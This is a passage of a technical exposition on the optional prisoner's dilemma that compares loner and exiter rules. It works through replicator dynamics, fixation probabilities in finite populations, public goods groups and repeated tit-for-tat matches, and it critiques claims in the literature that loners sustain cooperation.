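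Participation peaks when the bracket in the equation for p is zero. For b = 1.5 and σ = 0.3, this happens at f ≈ 0.215, whatever the starting point. Since f only falls, participation rises and then declines if the population starts above 0.215, and only declines if it starts below. The constant gives the size of the peak. In the population that starts with p = 0.2 and f = 0.5, participation rises from 20% to 42%. Over the same period, defectors grow from 10% to 33% of the population, while cooperators fall slightly, from 10% to about 9%.

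A start with fewer defectors does much more for cooperators. This is the course of the population in which 1% play and 99% of them cooperate:

| f | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99% | 0.01% | 99.0% | Start |
| 0.80 | 39.3% | 9.8% | 50.8% | Cooperators spread |
| 0.65 | 48.5% | 26.1% | 25.4% | Cooperators near their peak |
| 0.215 | 20.5% | 74.7% | 4.8% | Participation at its peak |
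| 0.13 | 12.0% | 80.5% | 7.4% | Defectors near their peak |
| 0.05 | 0.4% | 7.6% | 92.0% | Loners return |
| 0.03 | Under 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.99% | Almost everyone opts out |

The constant also implies that f and p both approach zero on every such course. If f levelled off at a positive value, the constant would hold p at a positive value too, and with people still playing, f would go on falling. As f approaches zero, σ/f grows without limit and outweighs the term in ln f, so ln(p/(1 − p)) has to fall without limit to compensate, and p goes to zero.

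If we run the equation backwards in time, f approaches 1, the term in ln(1 − f) grows without limit, and p again goes to zero. Every path that includes all three types therefore leaves the all-loner state and returns to it, which is called a homoclinic orbit. Hauert and colleagues found the same orbits in groups when a contribution to the common pool earns a low return. They note that every orbit there approaches the all-loner state, but that the state is not Lyapunov stable. Lyapunov stability requires a population that starts close enough to a state to stay close to it, and here some populations that start very close move far away before they return.

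This also explains how Szabó and Hauert can correctly list the all-loner state as one of three unstable fixed points and also report that a well-mixed population always approaches it. Their imitation rule differs from the replicator equation because people sometimes copy a strategy with a lower payoff, but the population still ended with only loners, and changing the parameters did not alter this.

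How far the population travels depends on how few defectors the disturbance contains:

| Cooperators among those who first play | Peak participation if 1% start to play | Peak participation if 0.1% start to play |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 40% | 6% |
| 99% | 95% | 66% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% |

Each entry comes from setting the constant's starting value equal to its value at f = 0.215. A small disturbance with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors produces hardly any burst. The largest bursts need an almost pure group of cooperators, and the bottom right entry assumes one defector per million people. With no defectors, cooperators would take over the whole population and keep it until a defector appeared.

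A population that has returned to all-loner stays near that state until something outside the replicator equation, such as a mistake or a newcomer, brings in more cooperators. In *The Dynamics of Public Goods*, Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004) write that the low-return group game remains at all-loner "except for brief intermittent bursts of cooperation due to random shocks".

The constant can also be used to check a simulation. A program that solves the replicator equation for the loner game should give the same value at every step, apart from rounding, and participation should peak at the predicted f. If the value drifts, the time steps are too long or the payoffs are wrong. The check doesn't apply to exiters, because the value changes over time when τ is below σ.

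### Why a small disturbance of all-exit does not grow

If the same 1% of players, 99% of them cooperators, enter a population of exiters, a cooperator now earns 0.0099 and a defector about 0.015, while an exiter earns 0.30. Cooperators and defectors both start to decline immediately. Removing the last defectors would not stop the cooperators' decline, because they would still have too few partners.

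If the share of cooperators, x, starts below σ/b, which is 20% here, participation never increases, whatever the mix of defectors and exiters. Below that threshold, cooperators and defectors both earn less than σ, the exiters' payoff, so the share of exiters rises until almost nobody plays. Cooperators earn the least of the three types, so their share falls and x stays below 20%.

When cooperators make up between 20% and 30% of the population, defectors can out-earn exiters for a time, but cooperators cannot. Above 30%, cooperators can too, and a temporary rise like the one among loners becomes possible. Starting there would take more than a small disturbance, since nearly a third of the population would have to begin cooperating at about the same time.

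For τ from 0 to σ, participation is certain to fall if x is below (σ − τ)/(b − τ). This threshold is 20% for exiters and about 11% when an abandoned partner recovers half the fallback. For loners it is zero, so no value of x guarantees a fall.

### The claim that loners sustain coexistence

Several later papers say that loners sustain cooperation through cyclic dominance, but don't mention that this fails in one-shot pairwise games in a well-mixed population. Song and Han write that a cycle among the three strategies maintains cooperation in the optional prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation in costly-access environments* says in its introduction that loners cause circular orbits in well-mixed populations. In their 2026 paper on reputation, Shen and colleagues write that an exit option can allow cooperation to persist by generating cyclic dominance, but they do not mention group size.

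Szabó and Hauert had already written in 2002 that periodic oscillations in well-mixed populations require groups larger than two, and that "pairwise interactions invariably lead to homogenous states of loners". They did report lasting coexistence, but on networks, where players meet only their neighbours.

The group result does not carry over to pairs. In the model of Hauert and colleagues, up to N players join a group and divide equally a pool worth r times their total contributions. Coexistence requires r > 2, but when all N join, the game is a social dilemma only if r < N, since otherwise a contributor would get back at least what she paid in. Both conditions cannot hold when N = 2. For pairs, the defector's advantage, in units of one contribution, reduces to (1 − r/2)(1 − z), which is positive whenever r < 2 and somebody plays. In larger groups it can turn negative when most people stay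 out, because a contributor gets back more than she paid in if fewer than r players join.

The weak game has an even shorter proof. Defectors earn (b − 1)x more than cooperators whenever there are any cooperators, so f always falls. This rules out closed orbits, which would have to return f to its starting value, and any rest point at which all three types are present. The partner's payoff cancels from the comparison, so the proof covers loners, exiters and every value of τ between them.

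The phrase "cyclic dominance" is still accurate for loners if it refers only to which strategy displaces which. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a loop in which loners invade defectors, defectors invade cooperators, and cooperators invade loners. Each step occurs when only its two strategies are present. With all three present, the population goes around the loop at most once and stops at all-loner. If exiters replace loners, cooperators can invade them only when cooperators exceed 30% of the population, so the loop breaks at all-exit even with only those two strategies present.

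Song and Han's results fit this better than their introductory remark does. In their one-shot game, where players can first promise to cooperate, cooperation falls to nearly zero and most players exit if the promise has even a small cost.

Under both rules, a large well-mixed population that plays once in pairs ends in non-participation. A small group of cooperators can disturb that outcome among loners if it contains few enough defectors, but not among exiters. If a simulation of the loner game still shows cooperation returning repeatedly, the program must include something that the replicator equation leaves out, most often a small rate of random strategy changes that keeps reintroducing cooperators among the loners.

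## Small populations, rare mutations and larger groups

The replicator equation leaves out luck. In a population of 100, a strategy can spread although it earns less than its rivals, because a few people happen to copy the wrong person. A common way to model this is to pick two players at random at each step and let one compare her average payoff with the other's. She copies the other's strategy with probability

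1/(1 + e^(−s × difference))

where the difference is the other player's payoff minus her own, and s is the selection strength. At s = 0 she tosses a coin. A cooperator who earns 0 and compares herself with an exiter who earns 0.3 copies him with probability 51% at s = 0.2, 57% at s = 1 and 95% at s = 10.

Suppose one player in a uniform population of N switches to a new strategy. The fixation probability, ρ, is the chance that this strategy eventually takes over the whole population. Let d₁ be the newcomer's payoff minus the residents' when she is alone, d₂ the same difference when two players use the new strategy, and so on. Traulsen and Hauert, who write w for the selection strength, derive

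ρ = 1/[1 + e^(−s d₁) + e^(−s(d₁ + d₂)) + … + e^(−s(d₁ + … + d_(N−1)))]

If both strategies always earn the same, every term is 1 and ρ = 1/N. If the newcomers earn less while they are rare, the terms are large and the probability is small, even if the newcomers would do well once they were common. The same formula holds for the Moran process, in which players reproduce in proportion to fitness, if fitness is e^(s × payoff).

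### Jumping between uniform populations

Players may also occasionally switch to a random strategy, which modellers call mutation. If mutations are rare enough, each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The population is then uniform almost all the time and jumps between all-cooperate, all-defect and all-opt-out. We need only the six fixation probabilities between pairs of strategies to find how long it spends in each state.

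In *Social Control and the Social Contract*, Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues (2010) require a mutation rate far below 1/N², which is one in 10,000 for a population of 100. They also require that no two strategies coexist stably, since the population would then stay mixed. This second condition holds only for τ up to σ; above σ, defectors and players who opt out settle into a mixture.

Traulsen and Hauert apply the method to a public goods game with loners under very strong selection, where players always copy whoever earns more. The same steps work for pairs in the weak game:

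- In an all-cooperate population, a defector always takes over and a loner always fails. Half of all mutants are defectors, so half of all mutations end the cooperation.
- In an all-defect population, a loner always takes over and a cooperator always fails, so again half of all mutations bring a change.
- In an all-loner population, a lone cooperator earns σ like everyone else, so a coin toss decides whether she gains a companion or disappears. Two cooperators earn slightly more than σ and always take over. A lone defector also breaks even, but a second defector makes both worse off, so defectors fail. Only a quarter of all mutations bring a change.

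The population stays in the all-loner state twice as long as in the all-cooperator or all-defector state, so it spends 1/2 of its time as loners, 1/4 cooperating and 1/4 defecting. Without the loner option, it would defect almost all the time. At σ = 0.3, the average payoff is 0.40, compared with 0 in the compulsory game.

With exiters, the first two steps are unchanged. In an all-exit population, the first cooperator earns 0 while everyone else earns σ, so she always fails to spread, and so does the first defector. Once the population reaches all-exit, it therefore stays there. The share of exiters is 1, the shares of cooperators and defectors are 0, and the average payoff is 0.30.

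The whole difference arises because a cooperator and a loner who meet don't play the game. The first cooperator in a population of loners therefore earns the same payoff as they do, so selection neither favors nor opposes her, and random drift can produce a second cooperator for her to play with.

### Weaker selection reopens the route

A population can leave the all-exit state if players sometimes copy a strategy with a lower payoff. The table gives the fixation probabilities for N = 100, b = 1.5 and σ = 0.3, calculated from the formula above. A neutral newcomer would have a fixation probability of 0.01.

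| A single newcomer takes over | s = 0.2 | s = 1 | s = 10 | Very large s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator among loners | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Cooperator among exiters | 0.0078 | 0.00040 | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0 |
| Defector among cooperators, either rule | 0.085 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Loner among defectors | 0.046 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Exiter among defectors | 0.058 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 1 |

The two rules differ little except in the top two rows. At s = 0.2, a single cooperator has a 1 in 128 chance of taking over a population of exiters, which is not much lower than the chance for a neutral mutant. At s = 1 the chance is about 1 in 2,500, and at s = 10 a takeover will never happen in practice.

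Combining these with the remaining probabilities gives the share of time in each state, rounded to the figures shown:

| Selection strength | Loner game: C, D, L | Exiter game: C, D, E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17%, 34%, 49% | 7%, 11%, 81% |
| 1 | 11%, 18%, 71% | 0.1%, 0.2%, 99.7% |
| 10 | 13%, 13%, 74% | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| Very large | 25%, 25%, 50% | 0%, 0%, 100% |

In their 2023 model with punishers, Shen and colleagues used N = 100 and s = 0.2 and found that ordinary cooperators could return from all-exit. They contrast this with an infinite population, where exiters take over if punishment is too weak. Population size only partly explains the difference, because in the game without punishers, a population of 100 also spends almost all its time at all-exit once s reaches 1.

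The loner column approaches 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 slowly as s increases. Two cooperators among 98 loners earn only 0.007 more than the loners, so even at s = 10 selection barely favors them. The strong-selection argument uses a probability of 1/2, which is approximately right here only when s is in the hundreds (at s = 500 it is 0.49). Sigmund and colleagues set s to 100,000 in simulations of 100 players. A simulation with s = 10 that shows cooperation 13% of the time is therefore not necessarily wrong.

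### The size of the barrier

We can estimate the cooperators' chance among exiters without adding up a hundred terms. The first cooperator earns about σ less than the exiters. Each further cooperator gives her one more partner, and the disadvantage shrinks steadily until cooperators make up a share σ of the population, when it reaches zero. Plotted against the number of cooperators, the disadvantage is a triangle of height σ and base σN. Its area is Nσ²/2, so the largest exponent in the formula is about

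**sNσ²/2**

For N = 100 and σ = 0.3, this gives a barrier of 4.5s, close to the exact maximum of 4.6s. The fixation probability falls roughly as e^(−barrier). Doubling the population raises the barrier as much as doubling the selection strength. With s = 1, a single cooperator has a 1 in 28 chance of taking over a population of 20, compared with about 1 in 2,500 for a population of 100.

The opt-out payoff matters even more, because it enters as a square. Halving σ to 0.15 cuts the barrier to a quarter.

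For other values of the partner's payoff, the triangle has height σ − τ and ends at the threshold x\* = (σ − τ)/(1 − τ), so the barrier is sN(σ − τ)²/[2(1 − τ)]. If an abandoned partner recovers half the fallback (τ = 0.15), the barrier is about 1.3s instead of 4.5s, and it vanishes when τ = σ.

When sN is well below 1, the barrier hardly matters and Traulsen and Hauert's one-third rule applies. In a large population where each of two strategies does best once it is common, a lone newcomer's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N if the threshold she must pass is below one third, because invaders meet their own type in about a third of their meetings, averaged over a takeover. For exiters the threshold is σ, so at σ = 0.3 very weak selection slightly favours the lone cooperator. At s = 0.01 her chance of taking over is 0.0101.

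The outcome of the exiter game depends on defectors as well as on cooperators and exiters. At s = 1, cooperators are over a hundred million times more likely to take over exiters than exiters are to take over cooperators, because the threshold of 0.3 is below one half. Yet the population spends 99.7% of its time at all-exit. Cooperators who take over soon lose to defectors, and defectors lose to exiters, so the population can return to all-exit without the unlikely direct jump from all-cooperate.

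### When cooperators outnumber defectors

Under very weak selection, all three types are present for almost equal shares of the time, and the remaining question is which is slightly ahead. Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2014), in *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs*, solved this for loners. They found that in a large well-mixed population with one type of loner, cooperators outnumber defectors if

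**3R + 2S > 2T + 3P**

The result assumes that sN is far below 1. Without the option to refuse, the condition would be R + S > T + P, which no prisoner's dilemma satisfies. Adding loners relaxes the condition, but some games still fail it. In the weak game, the relaxed condition is b < 1.5. In the exchanged-caps example, where R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, the left side of the relaxed condition is 6 and the right side is 9, so defectors still have the advantage.

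Their general method also covers exiters. In a large population, a strategy's score against each rival is its payoffs against itself and the rival, minus the rival's payoffs against that strategy and against itself. Strategies with a higher total score across all rivals are more common.

| Strategy | Score against the other willing type | Score against players who opt out |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R + S − T − P | R + τ − 2σ |
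| Defect | T + P − R − S | P + τ − 2σ |

Subtracting the defector's total from the cooperator's gives 2(R + S − T − P) + (R − P), which is positive exactly when the condition holds. Both σ and τ cancel, so the condition is the same for loners and exiters.

Jeong and colleagues comment on the absence of σ, the opt-out payoff, because raising it produces more loners and cooperators do better with more loners around. They explain that very weak selection shifts the loners' share only slightly from one third, and that this shift has an even smaller effect on cooperators.

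The partner's payoff does affect how cooperators and defectors compare with those who stay out, whose total is 4σ − R − P − 2τ. For b = 1.5 and σ = 0.3, the totals in a population with loners are 0.2 for cooperators, 0.2 for defectors and −0.4 for loners. In a population with exiters instead, they are −0.1 for cooperators, −0.1 for defectors and 0.2 for exiters. Loners are therefore the rarest type in the first case, and exiters are the most common in the second. The differences are tiny, with loners at about 33.1% and exiters at about 33.4% when sN = 0.1.

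Cooperators and defectors tie at b = 1.5 because that value lies exactly on the boundary. In a population of 100, defectors do slightly better because nobody plays against herself.

A modeller can also change the result by including opting out as two strategies instead of one. With n types of loner that earn identical payoffs, Jeong and colleagues' condition becomes (1 + n/2)R + S > T + (1 + n/2)P. With two types, the weak game satisfies it for every b below 2. The players have no better options than before, but random switching now leads to opting out twice as often. García and Traulsen (2025) warn in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that results in this field can depend on which strategies the modeller includes, and this is a simple example.

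The weak-selection condition does not apply to the earlier tables, where sN is 20 or more. Jeong and colleagues studied a game in which cooperating costs c and gives the partner a larger benefit. They found that, for large sN, cooperators outnumber defectors in a well-mixed population if the opt-out payoff exceeds c. The corresponding condition in the weak game is σ > b − 1, because loners must displace defectors faster than defectors displace cooperators. This condition fails when σ = 0.3 and b = 1.5, and at s = 1 defectors are indeed more common than cooperators under both rules.

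### Why larger groups can keep cycling

In a public goods game, cooperation can return without the help of chance. Suppose M people are invited to each group, each cooperator contributes 1 to a common pool, and the pool is multiplied by r. Loners earn σ, a payoff between 0 and r − 1, and so does a player who is willing to join but finds no one else in the group.

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, explain the cooperators' recovery with a statistical effect called Simpson's paradox. Suppose r = 5 and there are two groups of ten. In the first, eight cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 4 each. In the second, two cooperators earn 0 each and eight defectors earn 1 each. Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in both groups, but across the two groups the average cooperator earns 2.4 and the average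 defector 1.6, because most cooperators are in the group with higher payoffs.

Random sampling produces enough of this variation when groups are small, and groups become small when many people stay out. The defector's average advantage over the cooperator depends only on the loners' share, z:

F(z) = 1 + (r − 1)z^(M−1) − (r/M)(1 − z^M)/(1 − z)

For M = 5 and r = 3, defectors earn 0.40 more than cooperators when everyone joins, the two earn the same when 46% stay out, and cooperators earn 0.20 more when 80% stay out. Fellner, Latos and Suzuki (2018), in *Large-time asymptotics of a public goods game model with diffusion*, calculate how this difference changes when almost everyone is a loner. If a small share p of the population is willing to play, cooperators earn about (r − 2)(M − 1)p/2 more than defectors, so they do better there only if r exceeds 2.

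Hauert and colleagues find that when r is above 2 but below M, the shares of cooperators, defectors and loners oscillate steadily around a rest point. For M = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, the rest point has 27% cooperators, 27% defectors and 46% loners. When r is 2 or less, only brief bursts of cooperation occur.

In their 2001 paper, Hauert and colleagues show that all three types earn σ on average over a full cycle, so the oscillations do not raise anyone's payoff in the long run. They also show that cooperators make up an average of σ/(r − 1) of those who play. A more productive pool therefore raises the defectors' share. With σ = 1, for example, raising r from 3 to 4 lowers the cooperators' share from one half to one third.

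Large groups produce steady oscillations only if contributors recover part of their own contribution. Sigmund and colleagues study a version in which each contribution is divided only among the other members. Defectors then do better than contributors however small the group, and the infinite population always returns to all-loner, as it does with pairs. For finite populations, Sigmund and colleagues still obtain 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 in this version.

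### Groups with exiters

The loners become exiters if a willing player who finds no one else gets nothing instead of σ. We assume she also keeps her contribution, since there is no pool to pay it into. She is alone with probability z^(M−1), so cooperators and defectors both lose σz^(M−1) on average. Because they lose the same amount, F(z) does not change, and cooperators still outperform defectors when enough people stay out.

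Replacing loners with exiters changes how cooperation and defection compare with opting out. For example, with M = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, if 1% of the population cooperates and everyone else opts out, a cooperator has about a 4% chance (1 − 0.99⁴) of finding at least one partner, in which case she earns 2. Her average payoff is 1.04 with loners, slightly more than the 1 from opting out, but only 0.08 with exiters.

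A few cooperators or defectors among exiters therefore decline at the rate σ, and all-exit is stable for any r. The loop of displacement breaks at the same place as it does with pairs. Larger groups do make the gap easier to cross, because a cooperator has more chances to find a partner. Without defectors, cooperators displace exiters once their share exceeds

1 − [1 − σ/(r − 1)]^(1/(M−1))

With r = 3 and σ = 1, this threshold is 50% for pairs, 16% for groups of five and 7% for groups of ten. In a population of 100, the barrier to a lone cooperator falls from about 25s for pairs to about 7s for groups of five.

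The stable state at all-exit does not by itself rule out oscillations elsewhere, so we also have to follow the population away from it. The equation for f, the cooperators' share among those who play, stays the same under both rules:

df/dt = −f(1 − f)F(z)

The equations for z differ:

- With loners, dz/dt = z(1 − z)(1 − z^(M−1))[σ − f(r − 1)].
- With exiters, dz/dt = z(1 − z)[σ − f(r − 1)(1 − z^(M−1))].

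The example still has a rest point with 46% exiters, and cooperators are now 52% of those who play. But the rest point is unstable. A small departure from it grows about 2.6 times with each turn around it, so the population spirals outwards.

A population with exiters can't settle into a wider cycle either. Dividing both rates by f(1 − f)z(1 − z)(1 − z^(M−1)) changes the speed of travel but not the path. The rescaled flow preserves area with loners, which allows closed orbits, but expands area everywhere with exiters, so Dulac's criterion, a standard test for closed orbits, rules them out. Every population that starts with all three types ends at all-exit, unless it starts at the rest point or on the single path that leads to the threshold mix of cooperators and exiters.

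The same calculation with a general τ shows that any value below σ destroys the steady oscillations. If τ is slightly above σ, the oscillations die down and all three types coexist near the rest point. The closed orbits therefore require a stranded player to receive exactly what she would have earned by staying out. This sensitivity is a practical consequence of the loner dynamics being "highly degenerate", as Hauert and colleagues described them in 2001.

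García and Traulsen still treat the loner rule as standard. Several questions about exit from groups remain open. The argument above applies to an infinite population that follows the replicator equation. It doesn't show how often a finite population with all three types would escape from all-exit, or what happens when mutations are common enough for several strategies to be present at once.

The payoff rule also needs more thought. Giving a zero payoff only to a player left entirely alone is the mildest way to extend exit to groups. If five researchers plan a project that needs all five, one departure ruins it for the other four, even though none of them is alone. Exiters would then affect payoffs long before only one willing player remained, and F(z) would have to be recalculated. F(z) would also change if a lone cooperator lost her contribution, because defectors would not share that loss.

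## Repeated games in which players opt out of the whole match

In the supplement to their paper on exit rights, Shen and colleagues also let partners meet repeatedly. Each round is the last with probability q, so a match lasts 1/q rounds on average. Cooperators play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. Defectors always defect. Exiters decide before the first round and stay out of the whole match, so nobody leaves in response to what a partner has done.

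Two cooperators each earn 1 per round, or 1/q in all. A defector who meets a cooperator earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the cooperator then defects too. In Shen and colleagues' model, a player who exits receives σ for every expected round, or σ/q in all. The table gives the totals for b = 1.5, q = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, when a match lasts five rounds on average. Its last column adds the loner counterpart, in which both players receive their fallback payoffs for the whole match.

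| Own behaviour | Against C | Against D | Against E | Against L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (tit-for-tat) | 1/q = 5 | 0 | 0 | σ/q = 1.5 |
| Defect | b = 1.5 | 0 | 0 | σ/q = 1.5 |
| Opt out | σ/q = 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A defector's total against a cooperator equals the total from opting out only because of the numbers chosen here.

Multiplying every entry by q gives payoffs per expected round, which are easier to compare with the one-shot game:

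- Cooperators earn x + τz.
- Defectors earn qbx + τz.
- Players who opt out earn σ.

In the weak game, repetition replaces b with qb. The temptation of 1.5 falls to 0.3 because a defector collects it in only one round out of five. If qb is above 1, all the one-shot results hold with a smaller temptation. If qb is below 1, cooperators earn more than defectors whenever there are any cooperators. This happens when q < 1/b, meaning that a match lasts more than b rounds on average. Since b is below 2, an average of two rounds is always enough.

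### Two stable outcomes with exiters

The four rest points with exiters are in the same places as in the one-shot game, but some of their eigenvalues have changed sign. The figures are per expected round.

| Rest point | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | Defectors: qb − 1 = −0.7 | Exiters: σ − 1 = −0.7 | Stable if q < 1/b |
| All defect | Cooperators: 0 | Exiters: σ = 0.3 | Unstable |
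| All exit | Cooperators: −σ = −0.3 | Defectors: −σ = −0.3 | Stable |
| Cooperators σ, exiters 1 − σ | Along the line between all-cooperate and all-exit: σ(1 − σ) = 0.21 | Defectors: (qb − 1)σ = −0.21 | Unstable |

All-exit is stable however long the matches are, because a lone cooperator has nobody to play with. When only cooperators and exiters remain, the threshold between the two outcomes is x = σ, as it is without repetition. Longer matches don't lower this threshold, because the payoff from exit also grows with the length of the match.

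If defectors are also present, cooperators always take over once their share exceeds σ. They then earn x per round, more than the exiters' σ or the defectors' qbx, so their share keeps growing. Below σ, exiters earn the most, but cooperators can still take over if they gain enough from the defectors' decline.

With the numbers used here, we can calculate exactly where the boundary lies. Because qb equals σ, the quantity

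ln(1 + y/z) − (3/7)(y/x)

stays constant as the population changes. Its first term falls at the rate 0.3y and y/x falls at the rate 0.7y, so the two changes cancel. The population ends in full cooperation if the quantity is positive and in full exit if it is negative.

| Defectors at the start | Cooperators needed | Exiters at that boundary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% |
| 20% | 27% | 53% |
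| 50% | 21% | 29% |
| 80% | 13% | 7% |

Shen and colleagues say in their discussion that cooperators need an initial share above the exit payoff. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a smaller share can be enough when there are defectors to displace.

In the last row, cooperators need only 13% of the population, but they also have to outnumber exiters by two to one. If a population of defectors starts with 1% cooperators and 1% exiters, the exiters win easily because they earn 0.3 per round from the start, while cooperators earn 0.01 until they find more partners.

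### Every mixed start leads to cooperation with loners

With loners, the share f of cooperators among those who play and the share p of people who play change as follows:

df/dt = (1 − qb) f²(1 − f) p

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)[qbf + (1 − qb)f² − σ]

Both rates contain a factor p. Dividing it out changes how fast the population moves but not its path, and the equation for f then no longer depends on p. When q is below 1/b, f rises towards 1 from any positive value. As f rises, the bracket in the second equation approaches 1 − σ, which is positive, so p also rises towards 1. Every starting mix that contains all three types therefore ends in full cooperation.

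The all-loner state has two zero eigenvalues, as in the one-shot game, but because f now rises, a population that leaves it doesn't return.

Participation may first fall a long way. It declines until f reaches about 0.47, because until then the people who play earn less than σ on average. The constant derived for the one-shot loner game also holds here, with qb in place of b, and gives the lowest level of participation. In each row below, 20% of the population plays at the start.

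| Cooperators among those who play at the start | Lowest participation |
|---|---|
| 25% | 14% |
| 10% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 0.02% |

In the last case, only about two members of a population of 10,000 would still be playing, and chance could easily remove both. If cooperators and loners each start at 1% of the population and the rest are defectors, participation falls below one in a quadrillion. Under the replicator equation, the population still reaches full cooperation, but a real population would have no players left.

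### When the first defection costs the cooperator something

In the weak game, P and S are equal, so a cooperator loses nothing by testing a defector. In the full game, S is below P, so the test lowers the cooperator's payoff. If S is −0.5 and P is still 0, a cooperator who meets a defector ends the match with −0.5, or −0.1 per expected round.

Cooperators then earn more than defectors only if 0.7x > 0.1y, which means that f must exceed 12.5%. Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoners' Dilemma Game*, derives this tipping point for tit-for-tat against constant defection in a compulsory game. In the notation used here, and without his penalty for defectors, it is

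**f\* = (P − S) / [(R − P)/q − (T − P) + (P − S)]**

The numerator is what tit-for-tat loses to a defector in the first round. The denominator adds this loss to what tit-for-tat gains over defection when the partner also plays tit-for-tat. A longer match increases that gain while the loss stays the same, so the tipping point falls:

| Average length of a match | f\* with S = −0.5 |
|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 50% |
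| 5 rounds | 12.5% |
| 20 rounds | 2.6% |

Because τz cancels here too, f\* is the same with loners, with exiters and without any option to refuse. With loners, a population that starts above f\* ends in full cooperation, and one that starts below it ends with everyone opting out. For example, with 2% cooperators, 18% defectors and 80% loners, f is 10%. In the weak game, this population ends in full cooperation, but with a first-round loss of 0.5 it ends with everyone opting out. The result that every mixed start leads to cooperation therefore depends on P and S being equal.

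When the population includes exiters, cooperators need f to be above f\* and also need to be common enough in the whole population. A population that starts with 15% cooperators, 5% defectors and 80% exiters still ends in exit, even though f is 75%, well above f\*.

Kangas sometimes treats the tipping point as the share of players who will keep defecting. In one example the tipping point is 20% cooperation, and he concludes that roughly 80% of the population will cooperate and 20% will defect. But he also shows that the tipping point is unstable, so a population that starts above it should move to 100% cooperation.

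*Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives the match payoffs for any prisoner's dilemma. Two tit-for-tat players earn R/q each, and a defector earns T + (1 − q)P/q against one of them. All-cooperate is therefore stable against defectors if q < (R − P)/(T − P), and this threshold reduces to 1/b in the weak game. The paper uses w = 1 − q, the probability of another round, so comparing models requires checking which probability each formula uses.

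Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, study a loner model with S below P in which the tipping point can disappear. They set R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. If partners have a 90% chance of another round and living alone yields 2.5 per round, every population that starts with cooperators, defectors and loners ends in conditional cooperation. Their cooperators leave after a single defection and take the loner's payoff, rather than playing tit-for-tat. If they stayed and played tit-for-tat with the same payoffs, cooperation would spread only if cooperators made up more than 1/17, or about 6%, of those who play.

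### Exit that pays every round or only once

Shen and colleagues' payment of σ for every expected round suits a fallback that provides regular income. For example, a researcher who leaves for another long project earns something from it throughout the time the joint work would have taken. But a farmer who sells his share of the tools and leaves a collective receives a single payment, however long the collective would have lasted. His exit is worth σ over the whole match, or only qσ per expected round.

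With a single payment, cooperators earn x/q over a match and exiters earn σ, so the dividing share is x = qσ. The same b, q and σ give very different results:

| | σ in every expected round | σ once |
|---|---|---|
| Exit pays over the whole match | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Exit pays per expected round | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Cooperators needed to displace exiters | **30%** | **6%** |

If the fallback lasts for two of the five expected rounds, the threshold is 12%. If exiters receive the payoff only once, longer matches do help cooperators against them, because the gains from cooperation grow with the number of rounds while the exit payoff stays fixed. A paper that reports only "an exit payoff of 0.3" in a repeated game therefore omits how many rounds the payoff covers, which can change the threshold fivefold.

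A single exit payment can also stop exiters from displacing defectors, although this effect doesn't appear in the weak game, where P is 0. If P is 0.1, two defectors earn 0.5 each over a five-round match, which is more than a single exit payment of 0.3. Exiters can invade only if the payment exceeds P/q. If it doesn't, and S is below P, cooperators can't invade either, so all-defect is stable.

The threshold also depends on what the stranded partner earns. In the model of Shen and colleagues, a cooperator who meets an exiter earns nothing for the entire match. That is plausible if she has committed a whole season's work, but not if she can return to her own fallback after one wasted round. In that second case, with exit paying σ = 0.3 per round, she earns σ in every expected round but the first, so τ = (1 − q)σ = 0.24. The threshold (σ − τ)/(1 − τ) then falls from 30% to about 8%.

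In the weak game, the timing of the loners' payment doesn't affect the final outcome, provided both players receive the same amount. The path of f doesn't depend on σ, and two cooperators earn more than two loners either way. A smaller fallback payoff does, however, make the temporary fall in participation less severe.

### How much exit contributes to cooperation

Shen and colleagues write in their abstract that exit allows cooperation to "flourish in well-mixed populations when iterations or reputation are added". The calculations support the narrower claim that reciprocity makes cooperation stable and exit removes defection, but a population with too few cooperators still ends in exit.

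Even when play is compulsory, tit-for-tat displaces constant defection from any positive starting share in the weak game with q below 1/b, and from any share above f\* in the full game. In an infinite population, adding loners or exiters never lets cooperators succeed from a start below f\*, because opting out doesn't affect whether f rises or falls.

An exit option improves the result when cooperators would have failed without it. With P = 0, a population without an exit option that starts below f\* ends in mutual defection and earns 0, whereas exiters earn 0.3 per round. But an exit option can also prevent cooperation that would have succeeded. Equal numbers of cooperators and defectors would reach full cooperation without an exit option, but not if 80% of the population starts as exiters.

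In a finite population, opting out might still help indirectly by replacing defectors with players that cooperators can displace more easily. We can test this with the fixation formula for N = 100 and s = 1, using payoffs per expected round. A neutral newcomer would have a 1 in 100 chance of taking over.

| A single tit-for-tat player enters a population of | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|
| Loners | 1 in 16 |
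| Defectors, weak game | 1 in 16 |
| Defectors, S = −0.5 | 1 in 50 |
| Exiters who earn σ every round | 1 in 2,500 |
| Exiters who earn σ once | 1 in 23 |

Loners are easier to displace than defectors when a cooperator loses a lot from the first defection, so they can help a population move from all-defect to cooperation. But a cooperator is about fifty times less likely to take over a population of exiters who earn σ regularly than a population of defectors with S = −0.5. Exiters who earn σ only once are easier to displace than those defectors, so whether exit helps here depends on when exiters earn σ.

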